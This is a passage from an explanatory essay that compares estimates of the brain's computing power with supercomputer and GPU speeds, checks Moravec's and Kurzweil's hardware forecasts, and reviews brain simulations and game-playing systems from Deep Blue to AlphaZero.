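After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith concluded that a computer running the right software would probably need no more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match people at cognitive tasks. He put the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. Both judgements reflect his personal confidence. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

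Neuroscience gives reason for such caution. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed some structure but did not usefully explain how the chip processes information. If they fail on a device that engineers fully understand, they may also fail to show which details of a brain matter.

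"Enough to do the tasks" is a looser standard than "what the brain does". Carlsmith explained the difference with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river might count the bricks in an old one nearby and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not that 100,000 are necessary, since a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a sound estimate from the brain gives an amount of computing that would suffice, but the minimum could be much lower.

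### Computing inside the neuron

If a single neuron does complicated processing of its own, counting spikes at synapses misses most of the work. In a 2015 blog post, the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that this is the case. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals on neighbouring branches and sometimes cause the whole cell to fire. He compared one neuron to an entire convolutional network, a kind of neural network that finds patterns by passing small filters over its input. His calculation for the whole brain was:

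8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 firings per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 time steps × 250 dendrite branches × 5 time steps = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The 250 branches come from 50 dendrites with five branches each. The estimate includes time steps because electrical charge lingers in the cell, so recent inputs still affect what it does. Dettmers regarded the total as a lower bound, since it leaves out glia, learning, and the proteins and genes that alter how a neuron responds. He concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

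Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the multiplication because it counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although in most pairings the synapse is on a different branch. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches. For one neuron, that takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, which cuts the total by a factor of more than 240. A program could also store the neuron's current state and update it, removing most of the need for the two factors of five, and skip the many synapses that have received nothing lately. Byrnes put the combined saving at a factor of about 50,000, which would bring 10²¹ down to about 2 × 10¹⁶. He was arguing against the higher figure and asked readers not to treat the lower one as his own estimate.

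That objection is convincing, so 10²¹ has little support as a minimum. Dendrites may still take a lot of computing to model, however. Carlsmith cited a detailed neural-network model of a neuron that could also imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain, though he doubted that so much detail was necessary.

A disagreement about whether software can replace biology underlies the arithmetic. Dettmers thought it naive to expect programmers to outdo the brain, because neurons take a lot of food to maintain, so evolution must have selected strongly for efficiency, and because nobody yet understands how the brain learns. A decade later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers was still arguing from the physical limits of computation. But evolution worked with slow, unreliable cells and couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, so a silicon design could still be much more efficient.

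Byrnes later suggested that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. In the discussion below his post, *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi*, one commenter accepted the number of signals but objected that graphics chips reach their top speeds by multiplying complete grids of numbers, zeros included. Because the brain's connections are sparse, the commenter argued, a chip would have to process ten times as many entries, or 10¹⁵, a hundred times a second, so the same brain model would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another commenter calculated that storing one byte for each connection would take 68 terabytes, about 18 times the memory of a group of 48 graphics chips with more than enough raw speed. Byrnes replied that programmers don't have to build one virtual neuron for each real one, and that a chip might do the job of a hundred neurons in a quite different way.

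### Why the answers differ

Dividing each estimate by 10¹¹ neurons gives the average amount of computing per neuron. The table also includes figures for three levels of detail from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, as reported by AI Impacts.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Operations per second | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 10³ |
| Kurzweil, functional | What each brain region does | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵ |
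| Kurzweil, detailed | Every neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10² to 10⁶ |
| Carlsmith, functional | Networks that model the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10⁵ to 10⁹ |
| Carlsmith, functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10² to 3 × 10⁶ |
| Carlsmith, limit | Energy use (a ceiling) | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁸ to 7 × 10¹⁰ |
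| AI Impacts | Communication, converted from TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ |
| Dettmers | Processing within dendrites | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 10¹¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ |

The level of detail makes the largest difference to the estimate. Of Sandberg and Bostrom's three figures, the one for a chemical simulation is ten million times the one for a network of spiking neurons. They estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain, whereas Carlsmith estimated only what is needed to match its performance on tasks. An emulation may have to include chemistry that makes no difference to how well the brain does sums or recognises a face.

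The choice of unit also matters. Moravec treated a thousand neurons as one component, so he could ignore most of the signaling between them. Starting with synapses means counting at least a thousand parts per neuron and deciding how often each is active. Kurzweil assumed 100 signals per second and Carlsmith assumed one or fewer, which accounts for at least a hundredfold difference between their estimates.

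Experts also differ on what needs proving. Carlsmith found that some start with simple models of neurons and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. When there is little evidence either way, each group tends to keep its initial figure.

Recent work has done little to settle the matter. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ instead of deriving its own. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures civilisations by their computing capacity, uses the "brain-equivalent" as a deliberately rough unit and treats its counts as accurate to within a factor of ten. That margin applies to a model based on spikes, and according to the paper, including dendrites and then glia would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

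### What a thousandfold error costs

In a published discussion, *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil replied that underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

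His later formula for the price of computing allows a check. Kurzweil fitted the calculations per second that $1,000 buys to

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023, 10¹⁹ around 2031, 10²² around 2039 and 10²⁵ around 2046. The last three dates are about 9, 16 and 24 years after the first, close to the delays he gave Rothstein.

The reply depends on growth continuing to speed up. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, a thousandfold error delays the forecast by 20, 15 or 10 years, and a billionfold error by 60, 45 or 30. Even at the slowest rate, the delay is decades rather than centuries, so Kurzweil was right that exponential growth makes a forecast fairly tolerant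 of errors about the brain.

If the singularity is defined as the moment when a machine matches the brain's computing power, whether it has happened depends on which estimate of the brain is used. A machine running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would have a thousand times the necessary power by Moravec's figure, a hundredth of it by Kurzweil's detailed figure, and a ten-thousandth by Dettmers's. Kurzweil's reply addresses how long people would have to wait for a faster machine, but not whether the singularity has already happened.

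### Whether there is a single answer

The brain may not have a true number of operations per second for better neuroscience to find, though all of this assumes it does. Brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out, any figure in FLOP/s is a translation. Carlsmith made the same point by changing his bridge example to ask how many bricks an old steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until someone explains what the bricks are supposed to match. He sorted the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and found problems with each.

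The computing power needed to simulate something can also be a poor guide to how much computing it does. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' page gives the example of a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand smaller ones. Simulating the molecules in real time takes a powerful computer, while even a modest one can imitate a Z80, a simple early microprocessor. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the molecules do more useful computing.

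A brain is extremely slow at doing arithmetic on demand. Moravec put people's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. The same paper says that matching the brain's overall performance would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Both figures can be correct, because the first measures how fast a person follows instructions step by step and the second measures how fast a computer would have to run to do everything a person does. Which figure to use depends on what the machine has to match, and that can't be settled by measuring the brain.

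## Have machines already reached brain-level computation, and what followed?

Supercomputers passed the lower estimates of the brain's computing power between 2005 and 2011, when every AI program was still a narrow system. They passed some of the higher estimates only in the last few years, and only with less precise arithmetic. The date when machines matched the brain depends on which estimate is used, how precise the arithmetic must be, and whether the machine must be cheap.

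### When machines passed each figure

The dates for the largest machines come from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ranks them by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. For affordable processors, the table uses graphics cards that cost less than $2,000 at launch. Nvidia designed these cards mainly for video games, but they also suit neural networks because both require many simple calculations at once.

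| Operations per second | Estimate of the brain | Supercomputer | Affordable processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2005, BlueGene/L (64-bit) | By 2020, RTX 3080 (16-bit) |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | 2008, Roadrunner (64-bit) | 2025, RTX 5090 (4-bit) |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, functional | 2011, K computer (64-bit) | None by late 2026 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, detailed | By 2024, Aurora and Frontier (mixed precision); none at 64 bits | None by late 2026 |

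BlueGene/L, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, led TOP500's *June 2005* list (2005) with 1.368 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Roadrunner reached 1.026 × 10¹⁵ in TOP500's *June 2008* list (2008), and Japan's K computer reached 1.051 × 10¹⁶ in TOP500's *November 2011* list (2011). Fifteen years later, no ranked machine had reached 10¹⁹ at the same precision. China's LineShine led TOP500's *June 2026* list (2026) with 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine kept the lead in November, when all 500 machines had a combined speed of just under 2 × 10¹⁹.

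A separate "mixed-precision" test lets machines do much of the work with shorter numbers. Aurora, in Illinois, scored 1.06 × 10¹⁹ on it in May 2024, about ten times its score on the standard test, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024). Frontier, in Tennessee, scored 1.02 × 10¹⁹, according to AIwire's *Aurora Proves AI Supremacy, Snags Top AI Spot from Frontier* (2024). LineShine, the world's fastest machine on the standard test, is still below 10¹⁹ on this one because it has no AI chips and gains much less from shorter numbers.

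The choice of precision can matter more than the choice of machine. Nvidia rates its 2026 data-centre chip, Rubin, at 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 4 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers. It falls short of Moravec's figure for the brain at 64 bits but beats Kurzweil's functional figure at 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, too few for weather forecasting, but neural networks can work with such rough numbers, and Moravec allowed only one byte, or 8 bits, for each synapse. The shorter formats are probably the fairer comparison with a brain, though nobody has shown which one is right.

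Among the cheaper cards, Nvidia lists the RTX 3080 at 1.19 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and the RTX 5090 at 1.68 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 barely exceeds 10¹⁴. No affordable card has reached 10¹⁶, but Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre chip, performs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ with 4-bit numbers (Nvidia, 2025).

Computers are further from matching the brain's memory than its speed. The RTX 3080 matches Moravec's figure for speed, but its 10 gigabytes of memory are one ten-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he estimated for the brain. A rack of 72 Rubin chips comes close, with a total of up to about 75 terabytes.

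The ranking omits the largest collections of chips, because AI companies own them and rarely submit scores. The research group Epoch AI counts their capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In November 2026 the two biggest sites it tracks together had about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). That is about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, twice the figure that led Dettmers to rule out a singularity this century.

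### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted when machines of a given speed would arrive and what they would cost, so the hardware part of their forecasts is easy to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 | Early: about 10¹⁴ for that price by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998: supercomputers above 10¹⁴ within about a decade | Early: 2005 |
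| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in home computers before 2030 | Early: by 2020, with 16-bit numbers |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer around 2010 | About right: 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by 2020 | Missed, and still more than ten times short in 2026 |

Moravec forecast well even though he repeatedly raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his first estimate, in the 1970s, was 10¹² operations per second, which colleagues thought horribly pessimistic. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, used 10¹³. He then raised this to 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Computing had meanwhile become cheaper faster than he expected, so he could raise the target tenfold, lower the computer's price from $10,000 to $1,000, and still predict a date of about 2030.

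Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, told an AI conference that with petaflop machines (10¹⁵ operations per second), the field still seemed on track with the hardware side of Moravec's forecast. He also kept his own prediction that the singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030. He was right about the hardware, since the supercomputer Roadrunner was already two years old and ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain.

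Kurzweil's missed predictions are all about price. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 an ordinary computing device would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, put the device's price at about $6,000 and compared it with a version of an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and did 1.1 × 10¹³. The desktop was a poor choice for comparison, because by Carlsmith's figures a V100 graphics chip did about 10¹⁴ for roughly $10,000 at around the same time. Even against that chip, the prediction was too high by a factor of about 200.

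The gap has not closed since. Kurzweil's later formula for what $1,000 buys gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for 2026. The RTX 5080 launched in 2025 at $999 and does 9 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second with 4-bit numbers, but by September 2026 it cost $1,549, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. At that price, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹⁴, nearly 200 times less than the formula predicts. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices rose by another 35 per cent in three months. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on computing getting cheaper at an ever faster rate, but for private buyers it has lately become more expensive, largely because AI data centres are taking the components.

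### Piekniewski's missing bee

Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the field's promises, thinks Kurzweil's chart failed much earlier. The chart plots how much computing power $1,000 buys and compares it with various brains, predicting that it would reach an insect's level in 2001. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) compared a bee's abilities with those of military drones. A bee flies for miles over unfamiliar ground, picks out one kind of flower, collects nectar and finds its way home. A drone with those abilities could find an enemy target, drop a grenade and return by itself. Armies had strong reason to want such drones in the war in Ukraine, but the drones there were still under remote control. He concluded that the chart was off by at least 23 years and that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

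The argument counts against the view that brain-level hardware brings brain-level ability, but it doesn't show that the hardware was late. By Moravec's conversion, a robot running at 100 MIPS already had the computing power of a housefly in the 1990s, and a personal computer of 1998 was several times faster. If engineers in 2024 still couldn't build a bee, they were missing software, sensors or batteries, which a chart of computing prices doesn't measure. An army may also keep a pilot for reasons unrelated to what the machine can do.

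Piekniewski's new date is weaker than his criticism, because getting from a 23-year delay for the insect to the late 2040s for the human requires assuming that every animal on the chart is delayed by the same amount. Machines have not followed the order of the chart. By 2026 they could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, while many tasks that are easy for a mouse remained hard for robots. Moravec had expected something like this. He pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the last peaks. More fundamentally, Piekniewski doubts that what brains do is computation, and would rather call it control. If he is right, the labels don't belong on the chart, and his own corrected date loses its basis too.

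### Why parity was not enough

Machines first matched the brain's computing power in 2005 by Moravec's estimate, 2008 by Carlsmith's, and 2011 by Kurzweil's functional estimate. No runaway began in any of those years, and the AI of the time could not do most of what people do. Unless all three estimates are too low, matching the brain's computing power is not enough for a singularity.

A defender could reply that nobody tried. BlueGene/L and Roadrunner were used to simulate nuclear weapons and other physics. Moravec had foreseen this in 1998, when he asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available at little cost. He expected AI to be delayed until that much computing power was cheap. The reply is a good one, but it gives up the claim that parity is sufficient, because it adds the condition that many researchers can afford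 the hardware and know what to do with it. By his estimate, that condition was partly met around 2020, and the following six years were the most productive in the history of AI.

If the higher estimates are right and a brain needs 10¹⁹ or 10²¹ operations per second, machines have only just reached that level. A few years without runaway progress is then weak evidence that matching the brain's computing power doesn't cause it.

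### Does AI improve because hardware does?

According to Moravec, his Stanford adviser John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, often wrote that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to supply it. Moravec came to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision.

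His main evidence was what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars over long distances. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading text relied on letter features that people had coded by hand, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

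The timing fits his thesis, though the amount of data and the number of people working on the problem also changed in those years. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, later supplied a mechanism. Carlsmith observed that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the standard objection to Kurzweil in an article summarised in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. He argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Training is a way of building from scratch, with hardware doing much of the work.

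Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. If each instruction counts as one operation, a 1-MIPS computer of the kind McCarthy had in mind would need nearly three hours per picture and more than 300,000 years for the training. McCarthy could still be right that some undiscovered method would have run on a 1970s mainframe, but the methods people did discover would not have.

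### Thirty years of a brain

Multiplying Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the time a person has had to learn gives a total to set beside the training compute of AI models:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

A billion seconds is just under 32 years, so a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and its early thirties. Roadrunner would also have needed about 32 years to perform that many. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre, with 40,000 Rubin chips, would take an hour and three-quarters at its rated speed with 16-bit numbers.

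OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, a third of this lifetime total, and Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A total of 10²⁶ operations equals a hundred lifetimes of brain computation on Carlsmith's best guess, or one lifetime at the top of his plausible range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

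The comparison favors the brain in one respect, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with. A language model starts from random numbers and is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 5 × 10²¹ in three years, even without better chips. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, which seems to support McCarthy. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Moravec had said much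 the same in the 1970s, when he wanted a giant computer on which to evolve the algorithms.

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. In a 2021 essay, written partly as an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that the brain's operations per second are no better a guide, because a machine that works differently from the brain will use its computing differently. How much computing it needs depends on how much its builders know, which changes every year.

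The sixfold annual gain supports him, because a threshold that moves so quickly can't set a date for anything by itself. But his comparison with electric power goes too far, since more training compute has repeatedly made programs more capable, which more power has never done. The forecasts also did better than his argument would suggest. In 1998 many experienced AI researchers scoffed at Moravec's prediction that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and suggested a few centuries instead. The robots are behind, but planning around the 2020s was better preparation for what AI can now do than planning for centuries later. Moravec may have been partly lucky, because he could not have known how much computation training would need or how far better algorithms would reduce it.

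### Simulated brains

Some researchers have tried to use the hardware to simulate networks with as many neurons and synapses as a real brain. Unlike AI systems, these simulations succeed if they reproduce a brain's activity, even if they can't do anything useful.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | About 10¹⁵ | About 4 million times |
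| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 × 10¹² | Hundreds of times |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 1.04 × 10¹³ | 2,400 times |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 4.78 × 10¹³ | Roughly 65 to 120 times |

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich was the first to run a brain simulation at human scale, on a cluster of 27 processors that took 50 days to simulate one second. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich couldn't store the strengths of all the synapses, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step.

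IBM's run caused a public quarrel. The company announced that a team under Dharmendra Modha had passed the scale of a cat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Lausanne to simulate brain tissue in detail, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a hoax. Modha's team had modelled each neuron as a single point, without the branches and chemistry of a real cell, and Markram thought the result did not come close even to an ant's brain. He was a competitor with an interest in saying so, but he was right that one can tell little from a count of neurons about whether a network works like a cat's cortex. IBM's simulation produced none of a cat's behaviour. The Fudan team went somewhat further by fitting its model to brain scans, so that it reproduced patterns of activity in a resting person and responded to a simple visual task.

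The K computer's run provides a direct check on the estimates, because K was the first machine to pass Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second. It took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network with between 1 and 10 per cent of a human brain's synapses, depending on how many synapses the brain is assumed to have. Scaled up proportionally to a whole brain in real time, the simulation would need between 2 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²¹ operations per second, at least 20,000 times Kurzweil's figure. Much of the gap is probably waste, since processors in such simulations spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Kurzweil's figure was also meant for a functional simulation, and nobody has written one for a whole brain.

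## What did victories in games show?

A game-playing program only has to win and doesn't have to simulate a brain. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, people had long considered chess an ideal test of whether a computer could rival the brain, so a win over the world champion looked like a step towards human-level AI.

| System | Date and place | Opponent | Result | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
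| Deep Blue | February 1996, Philadelphia | Garry Kasparov | Lost 2–4 | About half the 1997 speed |
| Deep Blue | May 1997, New York | Garry Kasparov | Won 3½–2½ | 32 processors plus special chess chips |
| Watson | January 2011, Yorktown Heights | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores |
| AlphaGo | March 2016, Seoul | Lee Sedol | Won 4–1 | 48 TPUs |
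| AlphaZero | Results published December 2018 | Stockfish, a chess program | Won 155, drew 839, lost 6 | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaZero played another program because chess programs had already been stronger than any human for years.

### Deep Blue and search

Deep Blue won the first game in Philadelphia, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed, but Kasparov won the match. He wrote in Time magazine that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", but a weird and inflexible kind that left him a few more years ahead of computers. IBM then doubled the machine's speed, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played test games to find gaps in its chess knowledge. Expert commentators still unanimously predicted an easy win for Kasparov, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats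 Kasparov in Chess*. In the 1997 rematch, each side won one of the first two games, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match.

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the position at the end of each line using rules that people wrote, such as adding up the value of the remaining pieces. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play as well as they can. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking six turns ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of them, at best leaving about 54,000. For example, if one reply to a move wins the queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could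 look much further ahead than six turns.

Kasparov's sense that he was facing a mind came partly from a fault in the program. In the first game of the rematch, it made a strange move that looked to him like one only a person would play, and he suspected that IBM had cheated. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed years later that the program had failed to settle on a best move and had picked one at random, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*.

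### Watson and question answering

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show whose clues cover almost any subject and often involve puns or riddles. Players who buzz in and answer wrongly lose money, so they have to judge how sure they are before buzzing. Jennings had won 74 games in a row, and Rutter had won more than $3 million. Ferrucci (2013), who led IBM's project, dates the decisive round to 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast.

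Watson had no internet connection during play and relied on text that it had stored beforehand. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, described how it handled a clue:

1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of answer was wanted, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched its stored text and listed several hundred candidate answers.
3. Quick tests cut the list to about a hundred.
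4. It looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence.
5. It combined the scores into a level of confidence and buzzed only if the best answer's confidence was high enough.

One example is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Counting shared words gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly equal scores, but another program compared the grammar of the clue and the passage and gave a higher score to Nixon, who received the pardon.

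Watson's Jeopardy! contest left out clues that used pictures or sound, and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host. Watson also answered "Toronto" in a category called US Cities, an error no well-informed person would make, though it gave the answer with very low confidence. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful test of question answering, because large bets on a handful of clues can decide the winner.

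IBM (2010) put the speed of Watson's hardware at 80 teraflops, or 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is four-fifths of Moravec's estimate for a human brain. Watson was still a narrow system, and Ferrucci, quoted in IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, said that modelling the human brain was not the goal.

### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and self-play

Go was harder for computers than chess, partly because nobody could write good rules for scoring a position. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained neural networks to judge positions instead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo used two networks. One learned from the games of human experts which moves were worth considering, then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to estimate who would win from a given position. A method called Monte Carlo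 tree search used both networks to explore the most promising continuations.

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth, helped by a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo's mistake in reply. AlphaGo's victory was a surprise. Hassabis (2016), who ran DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that it came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

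The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and saw no human games. A single network takes a position and produces *p*, the probability of playing each move, and *v*, a forecast of the result. The search then looks ahead and arrives at better move probabilities, π. After each game, the program adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

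where z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network forecast 0.4 and won, the term is 0.36. The second gets smaller as the network's first impressions come closer to what the search found. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 TPUs to that version's 48. DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught program did, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it at Go. The human examples that helped the first AlphaGo may also have limited how well it played.

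AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a first test against Stockfish, which won none of the 100 games. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The longer match in the table, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), was a fairer test because it allowed three hours per game and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as it used in its own championship. AlphaZero also won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

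AlphaZero trained for about nine hours to play chess, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games during that time. A single TPU would have taken about five years to generate as many.

### Chess as a measure of the brain

Moravec used the 1997 match to check the 100 million MIPS that he had inferred from the retina. Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS to process chess moves as fast as Deep Blue's special chips. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, so the near-equal match seemed to confirm the figure:

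brain's computing power = 3 million MIPS ÷ 1/30 = 90 million MIPS

Moravec's efficiency figure of a thirtieth is a guess. He added in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone except Kasparov could reach it, but he had no measurement of it. If the true figure is a third, the match implies that the brain's computing power is 9 million MIPS, and if it is one in 3,000, the estimate rises to 9 billion. The result therefore supports 100 million MIPS only if there is already a reason to choose a thirtieth.

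The calculation also assumes that equal skill takes equal computing. According to DeepMind, a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves before deciding, while a conventional chess program considers tens of millions. The two could be equally strong while using very different amounts of computing.

Later chess programs make the problem worse. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a redesigned chip could examine about 30 million positions a second, and thought it might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion. Moravec's conversion works out to 15,000 instructions for each position that Deep Blue examined, so 30 million positions a second is 450,000 MIPS. If Kasparov's efficiency stays at 1/30, the estimate for the brain falls from 100 million MIPS to 13.5 million, although nothing about the brain has changed.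 Lowering his efficiency to about 1/220 would keep the estimate at 100 million, but that would be choosing the efficiency to fit the answer. Distillations notes that ordinary laptops now come with chess programs far stronger than Deep Blue, so the estimate would have kept falling.

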